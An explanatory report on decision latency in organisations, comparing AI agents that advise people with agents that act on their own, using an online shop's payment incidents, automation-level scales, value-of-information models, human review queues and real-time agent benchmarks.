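# Decision latency and the value of letting AI agents act

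## What decision latency is, and how advising differs from acting

Decision latency is the time between an observation and the moment when an action based on it takes effect. It includes the time spent getting the data to whoever will use it, analyzing it, deciding what to do and doing it, as well as any time a message sits unread. The delay matters because the world keeps changing in the meantime. If a shopkeeper counts the stock on Monday and sends the order on Thursday, the order doesn't account for what sold in between.

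Artificial intelligence changes which parts of the interval are slow. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can read a service's error logs and name a probable cause within a minute, while the engineer who could act on the answer is in a meeting. An organisation can use the model as an *advisory system*, which recommends actions for people to carry out, or as an *acting system*, which carries out actions itself through software tools, with or without a person's prior approval. Advice can become outdated before anyone reads it. A system that acts without approval avoids this delay, but its mistakes also take effect without anyone checking them first. Researchers disagree about whether the time saved is worth that risk.

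An online shop might use an AI agent to monitor its payment service. The shop's engineers regularly release new versions of the software, and occasionally a faulty release makes customers' payments fail at checkout. The fix is to withdraw the release and restore the previous version. The agent can detect the fault, but the shop decides whether the agent may also withdraw the release.

### Starting and stopping the clock

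An *observation* is a record of the state of some part of the world at a particular moment, such as the share of card payments that failed at 2:02 p.m. Its age is measured from 2:02, regardless of when anyone reads it.

Pan, Li and colleagues (2026) needed an exact measure of decision latency for *The World Won't Wait*, which tests agents in video games that keep running while the model thinks. If an agent observes the game at time *o*, answers at time *r*, and the game applies the answer at time *a*, then response latency is *r* − *o* and *action age* is *a* − *o*. Action age is decision latency measured for one action, and it exceeds response latency whenever a finished answer has to wait to be applied. One of their examples comes from a game of Snake that advances every 667 milliseconds. When the model observed the board at step 201, a left turn was safe. The model took 824 milliseconds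 to choose it, and the snake meanwhile moved down a square, so the turn led into a fatal obstacle at step 203.

*Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that control robots and other bodies, recommends reporting the same quantity, the time from when the observation is captured to when the action takes effect. Timing the model alone leaves out perception, communication and queuing, and in an office queuing may well account for most of the delay.

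Even so, two people can time the same incident and get very different numbers. Microsoft publishes a demonstration in which its operations agent withdraws a deliberately slowed release from a web application. The bad code goes live 30 seconds into the run, and by 1:00 the application is visibly slow. At about 5:00 an alert fires. The agent starts the withdrawal some four seconds later, and the application is healthy again at about 5:30. Counted from the alert, the decision latency is half a minute. Counted from the first slow responses it is four and a half minutes, nearly all of which passed before the agent had anything to work on. Both figures are honest, but only someone who knows the starting point can use them. (It is a staged fault, so the timeline illustrates the arithmetic and is poor evidence of how fast the agent would be on a bad night.)

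### The stages in between

The best-known way of dividing the interval comes from business computing. In the early 2000s Richard Hackathorn, writing about "business intelligence", the software that collects a company's records and reports on them, complained that the reports often led to nothing. His article *Minimizing Action Distance* (2003), which grew out of a column of September 2002, called the gap between having information and acting on it "action distance". The gap can be physical or social as well as temporal. Hackathorn compared it to an aircraft with its instruments in the tail and its controls in the nose, so that the pilot has to walk back to find out where the plane is heading and then walk forward to correct it. He thought companies often worked this way, with a committee or several managers between the information and the action.

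Action distance, measured as time, is the delay between a business transaction and an intelligent response to it. Hackathorn divided this delay into three parts. Data latency is the time until the record of the transaction is ready for analysis. Analysis latency is the time it takes to run the analysis, package the result and deliver it to the right person. Decision latency is the time that person needs to understand the information and respond.

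This report uses "decision latency" to mean the whole interval, which Hackathorn called "action distance." He used "decision latency" for only the last, human part of it.

Hackathorn expected technology to keep shortening the data and analysis delays until the human delay became the limiting one. His remedies were to alert the person, inform them about the situation and guide them by suggesting suitable actions. These are all forms of advice, and they left the decision to a person. In the article, he does not raise the possibility that software might make the decision as well.

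Three years later, Polites (2006), in *From Real-Time BI to the Real-Time Enterprise*, pointed out that the scheme leaves out the time needed to carry out a decision. Polites added this as a fourth stage, "action latency", arguing that a company gets little or no benefit from a decision until the response is complete. Sometimes this stage is negligible. In Polites's example, a web shop customer buys enough of a product to qualify for a promotion, which triggers the site to display the special offer at once, so all four stages take close to zero time. The web shop was already an acting system, though it could only follow the rule its programmers had written. Action latency can be long when the response requires changing a business process or a computer system.

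There are four stages: the data arrive, someone or something analyses them, someone or something decides, and the action takes effect. Polites acknowledged that a single response may loop back through earlier stages, so the total time may be easier to measure than the time each stage takes. It is also unclear which stage should include the time before anyone opens a message. Hackathorn counted delivery as part of analysis, but his first remedy for slow decisions was to alert the person, which implies that unread time belongs to the decision stage. It makes sense to count it there because it is time spent waiting for a decision.

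### What counts as an agent

In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) found no standard definition of "agent" and compared two companies' definitions. OpenAI's emphasizes results, describing "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's emphasizes who chooses the steps, describing language models that "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". The vagueness has practical effects. Lassiter and Bent cite a study by Shome and colleagues in which some people hesitated to give an agent any instruction because they could not tell how far it would go.

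An older textbook definition, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, counts as an agent anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors (reported in Feng, McDonald and Zhang, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, 2025). That definition includes a thermostat. Here *agent* means, more narrowly, an AI system that chooses its own steps towards a goal someone has given it and checks the result of each step before taking the next. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes this as a loop of planning, acting, observing and adjusting that continues until the task is done or the agent needs a person. In its example of an expenses claim, the model can read a receipt but needs access to the company's expenses software to file it.

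Whether a system is advisory or acting depends on who carries out the action that matters, so not every agent is an acting system. An agent may choose for itself which logs to open and which hypotheses to test, but if it then only writes a recommendation, it is an advisory system for the payment service.

### Degrees between advising and acting

Engineers had worked out the steps between the two extremes long before language models existed. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, described ten levels of automation. The table uses the later, more familiar wording of the levels and applies them to the shop.

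| Level | What the computer does | At the shop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Engineers find the fault and withdraw the release |
| 2–4 | Lists the options, narrows them to a few, or suggests one | The agent names the suspect release; an engineer withdraws it |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if a person approves | The agent withdraws the release once an engineer consents |
| 6 | Gives a person a limited time to stop it, then goes ahead | The agent announces the withdrawal and proceeds unless someone objects |
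| 7 | Acts, then always reports | The agent withdraws the release and tells the engineers |
| 8–9 | Acts, and reports only if asked or only if it decides to | Engineers may have to find out for themselves |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores people | Engineers have no part in it |

The line between advisory and acting systems falls between levels 4 and 5, where the computer begins to carry things out. The line between levels 5 and 6 matters more for decision latency, because that is where the wait for a person becomes limited. At level 5 the agent acts only after *approval*, a person's consent, so the release stays live until that person responds, however long that takes. At level 6 the agent announces an action and carries it out unless someone stops it within a set time, the *veto period*, so the wait has a known maximum. From level 7 upwards the agent acts without waiting for anyone.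 A company that "moves from advice to action" by going from level 4 to level 5 no longer needs its engineer to type the commands, but it may save very little time.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation, which a single scale from manual to automatic would hide. An agent that needs approval is typically close to fully automatic in gathering and analysing data, but depends on a person for the choice.

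These are nearly the same four stages that Hackathorn and Polites identified in business, though they asked how long each stage takes, whereas Parasuraman and colleagues asked who or what performs it. Together, the two accounts help in judging proposals to speed things up with AI, because automating a stage saves only the time that stage was taking. If a shop's alerts go unread, for example, better analysis will do little to speed up its response. Parasuraman and colleagues also warn that automation changes what people do rather than merely replacing them. The engineer who used to watch payment graphs now judges an agent's proposals, which may call for different skills.

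The levels are still influential, though Sheridan later expressed surprise at how seriously people had taken them. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which sorts companies' in-house agents by risk, traces its scale back to 1978. It adopts the scale of Feng and colleagues, who name five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator directs everything. An approver hears from the agent only when it gets stuck or needs approval for something consequential, and an observer can read the logs and pull an emergency switch.

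Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, and this argument matters more than their labels. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every step, while a less capable one can run unattended on a simple, well-defined task. If they are right, knowing that a model is good enough does not by itself settle how much an agent may do alone.

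Commercial products support this view, at least in that they make the level of autonomy a setting. Azure SRE Agent, Microsoft's agent for keeping cloud services running, has three modes. Microsoft says that in ReadOnly mode the agent monitors and never acts. In Review mode it proposes an action and a person approves or denies it. In Autonomous mode it acts at once and reports afterwards. These modes correspond roughly to levels 4, 5 and 7. Microsoft sets permissions, which determine what the agent can reach, separately from the mode, and the agent can act only if both allow it. Anthropic lets users choose "always allow", "needs approval" or "block" for each kind of action, so an agent may read a calendar freely but must ask before it sends an invitation. Because one agent can be at level 7 for reading logs and level 5 for withdrawing releases, it is usually better to ask how autonomous an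 agent is for a given kind of action than how autonomous it is overall.

### The payment service in figures

The shop's choice becomes definite once it has numbers. These are invented and deliberately round.

| Quantity | Figure |
|---|---|
| Loss while a faulty release stays live | $1,000 a minute |
| Share of the agent's alerts that are right | 90% |
| Time to withdraw a release, agent acting alone | 1 minute |
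| Time to withdraw a release, with approval | 16 minutes |
| Time to withdraw a release, without the agent | 60 minutes |
| Cost of a wrong withdrawal | $3,000 |
| Cost of one review | $50 |
| Share of wrong proposals that a review rejects | 80% |
| Share of right proposals that a review rejects | 0% |

All three times start from the first payment data in which the fault appears. The 16 minutes consist of 1 minute for the agent's work, 10 minutes until an engineer notices the proposal, and 5 minutes for the engineer to read it and decide.

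An alert is right if the release is faulty, and wrong if the release is sound and the payments are failing for another reason, such as a bank outage. Withdrawing a sound release is a wrong action. Its *error cost* is the $3,000, which covers the whole loss, including the work of putting the release back. The loss of $1,000 a minute applies only to faulty releases.

The $50 covers the engineer's attention but not what the shop loses while the proposal waits. The 80% is the reviewer's *catch rate*, the share of wrong proposals that the reviewer rejects. Here a review means one engineer looking at one proposal before anyone acts on it, though reviews can be arranged in other ways.

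Some of these assumptions are more favorable than reality. Real reviewers do turn down good proposals, and a shop loses more money per minute at noon than at four in the morning. The 10 minutes until someone notices is the least trustworthy figure, because it assumes that an engineer is on duty and not already busy with another alert. A payment service is also a production system, meaning that real customers depend on it, and Microsoft recommends Review mode for production systems.

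## Estimating how fast an observation loses its value

An observation loses value with time for two reasons. First, the world changes, so the observation is less likely to describe the present. Second, if the observation concerns something that is doing damage, the damage continues while people decide what to do, so acting on even an accurate observation prevents less of it. Suppose the shop's agent notices at 2:00 that a faulty release is making payments fail. By 2:16 another engineer may already have fixed the problem. If nobody has, the observation is still true, but the shop has lost $16,000.

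The two causes have different remedies. If a proposal has waited 15 minutes for approval, the agent can query the payment data again before it acts, which takes seconds and makes the observation current. The new query doesn't recover the sales already lost, however. So when someone claims that an alert "goes stale in ten minutes", it helps to ask which kind of decline they mean.

### What an observation is worth

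"Information Value Theory" (Howard, 1966) gives the standard definition of the *value of information*, which is the expected profit from deciding after learning the information minus the expected profit from deciding without it. The paper is reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984).

Howard's example is a company bidding for a contract. Its own cost could be anything from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid anything from 0 to 2, with all values equally likely. Without further information, the best bid is 1.25 and the expected profit is 27/96. Learning its exact cost before bidding would raise the company's expected profit by only 1/96, while learning the lowest rival bid would raise it by 27/96. The rival bid is only twice as uncertain as the cost, but knowing it is worth 27 times as much because the company can then control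 whether it wins the contract. The value of information depends on how much it can improve the decision. At the shop, a detailed explanation of why the release is faulty may be worth very little during the incident if the engineers would withdraw the release either way.

This calculation does not account for when the information arrives. In *Information Perishing and Replenishment*, a Stanford thesis that Howard supervised, Grum (1977) pointed out that the 1/96 is correct only if the clairvoyant arrives before the company submits its bid, but not so early that conditions have since changed. Grum used a small betting game to show what happens between these extremes. A hidden process moves between two states. It moves from state 1 to state 2 with 90% probability, and from state 2 to state 1 with 80% probability. In each round the player bets on a state, winning 100 if right and losing 100 if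 wrong. A player who knows only the probabilities should always bet on state 2, for an expected gain of 5.88 a round.

Suppose the player learns the starting state. This knowledge is worth 171.98 over the rest of the game if the player takes one round to react, and nothing if the player takes more than eight. By then the observation still carries some information, but it shifts the odds too little to change the bet.

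Grum called this decline "information perishing" and proved that it is inevitable when the rewards stay constant over time. The proof needed a definition of value, which earlier estimates had lacked. For example, Grum objects that the estimate that strategic intelligence in wartime loses 10% of its value a month doesn't define or quantify that value.

### Quantities that drift back to normal

To calculate a rate of decline, one needs a model of how the world changes. Many quantities, such as the number of visitors to a website, wander around a usual level and tend to return to it. The simplest continuous model of this is the *Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process*:

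dX = κ(θ − X)dt + σdW

Here X is the quantity and θ is its usual level. The rate κ (kappa) determines how strongly X returns to that level, σ (sigma) sets the size of the random shocks that push it away, and dW stands for the shocks.

Suppose someone observes X exactly and acts after a delay τ (tau). By then X has become

θ + (X_observed − θ)e^(−κτ) + the shocks since the observation.

The first two terms are the best forecast, and the shocks are the error. A shock that arrived *u* minutes ago has since shrunk by a factor of e^(−κu), so its variance has shrunk by the square of that, e^(−2κu). Adding up these variances means integrating σ²e^(−2κu) from *u* = 0 to *u* = τ, which gives

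error variance = (σ²/2κ)(1 − e^(−2κτ)).

The error variance is zero with no delay. With a very long delay it approaches σ²/2κ, which is also the error variance of someone who never looked and always guessed θ. If the cost of an error is proportional to its square, the value of the observation is the difference between these two people's errors:

value = (σ²/2κ)e^(−2κτ).

The value therefore falls by half every ln 2/(2κ).

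Suppose the shop's agent also adjusts the number of servers to the number of visitors, and that κ is 0.1 per minute. The half-life is then about 3.5 minutes, so a traffic reading keeps 82% of its value after 1 minute and 4% after 16. Cutting the delay from 16 minutes to 11 raises the remaining value from 4% to 11%. Cutting it from 6 minutes to 1 also saves five minutes, but it raises the remaining value from 30% to 82%, a gain about seven times as large.

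The correlation between an old reading and the present falls as e^(−κτ), with a half-life of 6.9 minutes here. The value of the reading falls as the square of the correlation, e^(−2κτ), so its half-life is only about 3.5 minutes. Someone who reads the half-life off a plot of the correlation will therefore overestimate the value's half-life by a factor of 2.

Real readings also contain errors. *A Framework for Characterising the Value of Information in Hidden Markov Models* (Wang, Badiu and Coon, 2021) adds measurement noise to the same process. Its model implies that noise lowers the starting value of a single reading but does not change its half-life. If the noise has the same variance as the traffic, a fresh reading is worth half as much as a fresh exact one, or the same as an exact reading that is 3.5 minutes old. A better sensor can therefore make up for some delay, but its reading can't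 be worth more than an exact reading of the same age.

### Sudden changes

A faulty release stays faulty until something changes it, such as an engineer intervening or another release replacing it. It doesn't drift back to normal. If such changes arrive at random at a constant rate λ (lambda), the chance that none has occurred after a delay τ is e^(−λτ).

Suppose that one relevant change occurs at the shop every 30 minutes on average, so λ is 1/30 per minute. This assumption is separate from the shop's other figures. The possible saving is the loss the shop avoids by withdrawing the release sooner than the 60 minutes it would take without the agent.

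| Delay | Chance that nothing has changed | Possible saving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute (agent acts alone) | 97% | $59,000 |
| 16 minutes (with approval) | 59% | $44,000 |
| 60 minutes (without the agent) | 14% | $0 |

Multiplying the two columns gives about $57,000 for acting alone and $26,000 for acting with approval. These figures are right only if every change makes the withdrawal worthless and nobody checks the data again first. A change might have no bearing on the fault, or the agent might repeat its query when the engineer consents. If the release is certain to stay faulty until someone withdraws it, only the last column matters, and approval costs the shop $15,000 in lost savings. Most incidents probably fall between these two cases.

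The saving falls in a straight line because the shop loses the same amount each minute, while the chance that nothing has changed falls fastest at the beginning. The difference hardly matters for short delays, since any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough interval.

### When older information is not simply worse

Uncertainty grows with an observation's age on average, but not after every observation, although these formulas suggest that it always does. Subedi and Shrestha (2026) show this in *Information Latency*, an economic study of lenders, insurers and others who act on old data. In their example, a borrower misses a payment, which is rare. Right afterwards, the lender can be fairly sure that the borrower is in trouble. Some time later, the borrower could plausibly have recovered or still be in trouble. Much later, the old report hardly matters, and the lender can be fairly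 sure that the borrower is doing fine, because most borrowers are.

The same would happen with outages at the shop's bank. Suppose that the bank is down 10% of the time and that an outage lasts 33 minutes on average. By Subedi and Shrestha's formula, uncertainty peaks 24 minutes after someone observes an outage, when the chance that the bank is down is 50%. After several hours the chance is close to 10%, so there is much less doubt. An alert of middling age may therefore be the one that most needs checking. A new report is still at least as useful as an old one on average, because anyone who has both can ignore the new one.

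Irregular updates are worse than regular ones, even if they are just as frequent. If a report arrives exactly every 30 days, its average age at a random moment is 15 days. If reports arrive at random, one every 30 days on average, the average age is 30 days, because a random moment is more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one. As Subedi and Shrestha note, the Landsat 8 and 9 satellites together pass over each place every eight days, but clouds can spoil the images, so a crop insurer's latest usable image may be much more than eight days old. If the shop's traffic readings arrive exactly every five minutes, the latest one retains 63% of its initial value on average. If they arrive at random with the same average gap, it retains 50%.

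Averaging the ages of actions can also understate the value left. If half of an agent's actions take effect after 1 minute and the other half need approval and take effect after 31, the average action age is 16 minutes. A traffic reading keeps 4% of its value at that age, but the average value left across the actions is 41%, because the fast ones keep 82% and the slow ones almost nothing. It is therefore better to calculate the value left for each action and average those values than to average the ages first.

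Fresher information can also harm people other than those who use it. If an insurer could follow a customer's health in real time and cancel the policy as soon as their health worsened, the customer would lose cover just when they needed it. Subedi and Shrestha show that delaying the insurer's information can then leave customers better off, provided that losing cover is harmful enough. They consider delay a second-best solution, because fresh information is at least as good where a contract or law can limit what the insurer does with it. Their example is the US CARD Act of 2009, which restricts how lenders may reprice existing balances but lets them keep their information up to date.

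### Age and value

Communications engineers measure how old information is by its *age of information*, which *Age and Value of Information* (Kosta, Pappas and colleagues, 2017) credits to a 2012 paper by Kaul, Yates and Gruteser. The age at time *t* is *t* − *u*, where *u* is the time at which the source generated the latest update that has arrived. It grows by one second every second until a newer update arrives. Action age is the age of information at the moment an action takes effect, if the action uses the latest update.

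Age is easy to measure because it needs only timestamps, but two readings of the same age can have very different values depending on what they describe. Wang and colleagues point out that a temperature reading may be good enough for a long time because temperature changes slowly, whereas the position of a moving device can be out of date almost at once.

One response is to convert age into a penalty. Kosta and colleagues propose three functions of age: a straight line, an exponential that rises ever faster and a logarithm that rises ever more slowly. They suggest the exponential when a source's successive values are barely related, the logarithm when they are strongly related and the straight line for cases in between. These are convenient approximations, but none would be right at long delays for a quantity that returns to normal. All three penalties grow without limit, while the error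 in the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck model levels off.

Even a well-chosen function of age leaves out the values of the readings, so keeping the data as fresh as possible doesn't keep the error as small as possible. In *Sampling for Remote Estimation through Queues*, Ornee and Sun (2019) worked out when a sensor should send readings of an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process over a slow channel. If the sensor can't use the readings to decide when to send, the best schedule depends on age. If it can, it does better to wait until the last reading has arrived, then send a new one once the receiver's estimate is wrong by more than a certain amount.

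Soleymani, Baras and Johansson (2024), in *Relation between Value and Age of Information in Feedback Control*, reach a similar conclusion for systems that steer something remotely, such as an unmanned vehicle. They prove that the value of sending an update depends on the gap between the sensor's estimate and the controller's estimate. The age of the controller's information affects this gap but doesn't determine it. Age alone would determine the update's value under a certain condition, but meeting that condition makes the system perform worse.

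For the shop, a rule such as "never act on data more than five minutes old" is easy to check but crude. A ten-minute-old reading may be fine if the failure rate has been normal all day, but even a two-minute-old reading may be misleading if the rate has just jumped.

### Measured declines

*Trading.* Financial markets provide some of the most precise measurements. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2013), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, used exchange data with millisecond timestamps from 2005 to 2011 to compare a future traded in Chicago with a fund traded in New York. Both follow the S&P 500 share index. Over a minute or more, their prices move almost perfectly together, but over 10 milliseconds the median correlation between their returns in 2011 was only 0.09. When one price jumps, a trader can briefly profit by buying the cheaper security and selling the other. Budish and colleagues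 counted about a thousand such opportunities a day, worth around $75 million a year.

The median opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. An order that took 7 milliseconds would have been in time for almost all of the opportunities in 2005 but only about half in 2011. The median profit per opportunity stayed at roughly 0.08 index points per unit traded. The observation was losing its value faster because competitors were getting faster. One firm spent an estimated $300 million on a straighter cable between New York and Chicago, which cut the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13, but microwave links soon made the cable obsolete.

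Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, could better study the traders who lost races because their stock exchange records include failed attempts to trade or cancel, which ordinary records of market prices leave out. For shares in the FTSE 100, an index of large British companies, they found about one race per minute per share. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second and made up about 20% of trading volume. The average race was worth only about half a price tick, the smallest step by which a price can change, but they estimate the total at stake in the world's stock markets at around $5 billion a year.

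In these races, a fast trader's gain is largely someone else's loss, so the value of speed to one firm is a poor measure of its value to everyone. Budish and colleagues regard the spending on speed as socially wasteful and would replace continuous trading with auctions at short, fixed intervals. They calculate that with one auction a second, being a millisecond faster would be worth a thousandth of what it is worth now. Changing a market's rules can therefore make observations lose their value more slowly.

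*Sepsis.* In medicine the decline is much slower and harder to measure. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and New York State requires its hospitals to treat it according to a protocol. *Time to Treatment and Mortality during Mandated Emergency Care for Sepsis* (Seymour et al., 2017) analysed 49,331 patients at 149 of these hospitals. Each additional hour staff took to complete a set of first steps, including blood tests and antibiotics, was associated with 4% higher odds of dying in hospital. About 23% of the patients died, so this is a rise in the risk of death of roughly 0.7 percentage points an hour. Delays in giving antibiotics had a similar association with death, but delays in completing the initial dose of intravenous fluids had no clear association.

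The study was observational, so its estimate could be biased in either direction. Doctors tend to treat the most obviously ill patients first, which makes speed look less useful than it is. Speed may also look more useful than it is, because well-run hospitals may be both faster and better in other ways. Seymour and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients and hospitals, but such adjustments are never complete.

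A later randomised trial found no benefit from giving antibiotics earlier. Alam and colleagues (2018), in *Prehospital antibiotics in the ambulance for sepsis*, assigned 2,698 Dutch patients either to receive antibiotics in the ambulance or to wait for usual hospital care. The ambulance group received them about an hour and a half earlier, but 8% of patients in each group died within 28 days. Few of these patients were in septic shock, the most dangerous form, so the trial doesn't show that delay is harmless for the sickest. The 2021 international guidelines, the *Surviving Sepsis Campaign*, recommend antibiotics within an hour for patients who are in shock or very likely to have sepsis, but allow up to three hours for investigation if sepsis is only possible and there is no shock. A single curve for the effect of delay on all patients would hide this difference.

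*Network intrusion.* An intruder who gets into one computer usually tries to move on to others, and is much harder to remove after doing so. The security company CrowdStrike calls the time between the initial break-in and that move "breakout time". According to its *2026 Global Threat Report*, the average for criminal intrusions was 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest took 27 seconds. Its earlier reports gave averages of 48 minutes for 2024 and 62 minutes for 2023. CrowdStrike sells protection against intrusions, and its figures cover only those it observed, but the downward trend is clear enough.

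If intruders moved beyond the first computer at a constant rate, an average of 29 minutes would mean that 58% were still confined to it after 16 minutes, compared with 72% at the 2024 average. This would strengthen the case for automatic containment, but the average doesn't show whether the rate is constant. Half the intruders might take 2 minutes and the other half 56, which also averages 29. Half would then have escaped after 3 minutes, rather than the 10% that a constant rate implies. Deciding how quickly to respond therefore requires knowing the whole distribution.

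### Fitting a curve from logs

An organisation can often estimate its own curve from records it already has. For the first cause of decline, the changing world, it doesn't need records of past incidents. The shop can take old traffic readings and check how well each one predicted the traffic 1, 5, 15 and 60 minutes later. If the logarithm of the correlation between earlier and later readings falls in a roughly straight line as the delay grows, the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck model is reasonable and the slope is −κ. Otherwise, the shop can use the measured prediction errors instead of the formula.

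For sudden changes, the shop needs to know how long each observation stayed true. Often nobody knows, because an engineer fixed the fault before it changed. Leaving out these cases would bias the estimate, since the faults that go longest without changing are the most likely to be fixed first. The simplest remedy is to divide the number of changes by the total time in which the shop could have seen one. If the shop followed its past faults for a total of 600 minutes and saw 20 changes, λ is 20/600 per minute, or one change every 30 minutes.

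Twenty changes, however, give only a rough estimate. If they arrive at random, the true average interval could plausibly be from 19 to 49 minutes, so the chance that nothing has changed after 16 minutes, which the table gives as 59%, could be from 44% to 72%. The shop should also check whether the rate is constant by plotting the share of observations that are still true against their age. The Kaplan-Meier estimator can be used to calculate this share while accounting for cases that ended early.

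Harm is harder to estimate because engineers probably rush to the worst failures and leave minor ones until later, so slow responses may look less harmful than fast ones in the logs. This is the same bias as in the sepsis study. The shop can compare incidents that were equally severe when they began, or look at delays unrelated to the incident, such as when an engineer was on a train. It should also record the loss minute by minute, because a total for each incident can't show whether most of the damage came early or late.

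Finally, the shop should check the shape of the data before fitting a straight line. Suppose someone spots a wrong address on a parcel 20 minutes before the delivery van leaves. Correcting it in time saves $100, and correcting it afterwards saves nothing. The logs contain four such cases, with action ages of 5, 15, 25 and 35 minutes, and savings of $100, $100, $0 and $0. The best-fitting straight line falls by $4 a minute. It predicts that cutting the delay from 35 minutes to 25 will save $40, but this saves nothing because the van has left in both cases. It also predicts that cutting the delay from 21 minutes to 19 will save only $8, but this saves the full $100.

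## Measuring the delay from observation to action

An organisation needs to know its total delay to use a curve of declining value, and it needs to know how long each stage takes to shorten that delay. Both require recording when each stage ends. People's response time and the model's reasoning time need particular care, because response time can grow suddenly as requests pile up and most tests of AI agents ignore reasoning time.

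### A timestamp for each stage

Suppose the shop's agent has to ask for approval before it withdraws a release. An incident might then take the shop's usual 16 minutes in total. Suppose also that the agent's one minute consists of 40 seconds of analysis and 20 seconds of carrying out the withdrawal.

| Event | Time | Since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| The payment data first show the fault | 2:00:00 | |
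| The agent sends its proposal | 2:00:40 | 40 seconds |
| An engineer opens the proposal | 2:10:40 | 10 minutes |
| The engineer approves it | 2:15:40 | 5 minutes |
| The previous version is running again | 2:16:00 | 20 seconds |

The action age is the last recorded time minus the first. The log should start before the alert, as Microsoft's demonstration showed, and continue after someone issues a command, because the old version takes a while to start. If the payment data reach the agent late, the shop should also record when they arrive.

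Logs often don't record when the engineer opens the proposal. The shop then sees only that 15 minutes passed between the proposal and the approval. It might ask the agent for shorter proposals because it thinks its engineers read slowly, even though 10 of those minutes passed before anyone opened the proposal.

Some proposals never get an answer. Leaving them out would make the reviewers look faster than they are, so the shop should include them, again using the Kaplan-Meier estimator.

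### Why the average is not enough

Suppose engineers notice nine proposals in ten after 2 minutes, but the tenth after 82 minutes because nobody is at a desk. The average is still 10 minutes, although no proposal waits close to 10 minutes. Nine withdrawals in ten now take 8 minutes each, and the tenth takes 88, which is longer than the 60 minutes the shop would need without the agent. The slow tenth also accounts for 82% of the total time proposals spend unread. Paying someone to be on call would therefore save much more time than teaching the engineers to read faster.

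Besides the average, it is therefore worth reporting the median, which half the cases exceed, and the 95th percentile, which one in twenty exceeds. Here the median wait is 2 minutes and the 95th percentile is 82 minutes.

AI models also respond slowly at times. Pan and colleagues timed 13 models in their games, including Snake, which advances every 0.67 seconds. A preview model from Alibaba Cloud had a median response time of 0.53 seconds, but its 95th percentile was 6.5 seconds, or about ten moves in Snake. Clef 27B had a slightly slower median of 0.58 seconds, but its 95th percentile was only 0.63 seconds. Clef scored 22.71 points out of 100 and the preview model scored 0.12, so anyone choosing by the median would have picked the lower-scoring model. Slow responses may explain only part of the gap, because the two models probably differ in skill as well.

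The average times of the stages add up to the average total time, but their 95th percentiles generally don't add up to the 95th percentile of the total, because the same incident is seldom slow at every stage. The shop should calculate that percentile from each incident's total time.

### How a review queue grows

A reviewer can look at only one proposal at a time, so the others wait. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a simple formula for the average time between a proposal's arrival and the reviewer's decision:

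mean time = 1/(μ − λ)

Here μ (mu) is the number of proposals the reviewer can handle in an hour, and λ is the number that arrive in an hour. (In the previous section λ was the rate of sudden changes.)

The formula for the mean time, T, follows from the average number of proposals present at any moment, including the one under review. That number is λT. For example, if 15 arrive every hour and each stays for a fifth of an hour, there are 3 on average. An average of λT others are therefore ahead of each new proposal when it arrives. The reviewer needs an average of 1/μ hours for each of those and another 1/μ for the new one, so T = (λT + 1)/μ. Solving for T gives 1/(μ − λ).

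For a reviewer who can handle 20 proposals an hour, or one every 3 minutes, the results are:

| Proposals arriving per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Mean time to a decision | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 6 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 15 | 75% | 12 minutes | 36 minutes |
| 18 | 90% | 30 minutes | 90 minutes |
| 19 | 95% | 60 minutes | 3 hours |

Increasing the load from 15 proposals an hour to 19, or by about a quarter, makes the mean time five times as long. At 20 or more, the queue grows without limit. At 19, the reviewer has a one-hour queue but is still idle 5% of the time, so a manager who tries to keep reviewers fully occupied will slow decisions down.

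The shop's figures fit this model. An engineer who needs 5 minutes per review can handle 12 an hour. If 8 proposals arrive each hour, each takes 15 minutes on average, with 10 minutes of waiting and 5 of reading. With 9 the average would be 20 minutes, and with 11 it would be an hour. The ninth proposal also lengthens the wait for the other eight, so the total time proposals spend waiting and being reviewed rises from 120 to 180 minutes for every hour of work. An agent that asks about more things will therefore get slower answers to all of them, including the urgent ones.

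The formula assumes one reviewer who takes proposals in order, random arrivals at a steady rate, and review times that vary widely, with many short reviews and a few long ones. If every review took exactly the same time, the time spent waiting in the queue would halve, and the mean total time with 19 arrivals an hour would be about 32 minutes. Bursts of arrivals lengthen delays. If a bank outage sets off ten alerts at once, the last gets its decision after 30 minutes even if the reviewer had been idle until then. The formula also gives a long-run average. At 19 arrivals an hour, a queue that starts empty takes days to settle, so delays during a single shift may be shorter than those in the table. Reviewers may also hurry when the queue is long, which shortens it but may lower their catch rate.

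Adding a second reviewer to share the queue cuts the mean time at 19 proposals an hour from 60 minutes to just under 4. Sorting the queue by urgency can also help. If 2 of the 19 proposals are urgent and the reviewer interrupts other reviews to handle them, the urgent ones take 3.3 minutes on average, while the other 17 take 67 minutes instead of 60.

### How long the agent thinks

An agent that needs no approval still takes time to think. This delay doesn't show up in most tests because the environment pauses until the model answers. In October 2026, Pan and colleagues published RealtimeBench, a benchmark of games that keep running while the model thinks. It has 180 tasks in six types of game, including Mario, Snake and Tetris. The model reads a description of the game and chooses from a list of legal actions. The last command stays in force until the model answers, so Mario keeps running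 towards the enemy. Pan and colleagues set aside 120 tasks for developing agents and used the other 60 for the final scores. An agent scores 100 if it reaches a fixed target, such as clearing 25 pipes in Bird, a game about timing a bird's wing flaps.

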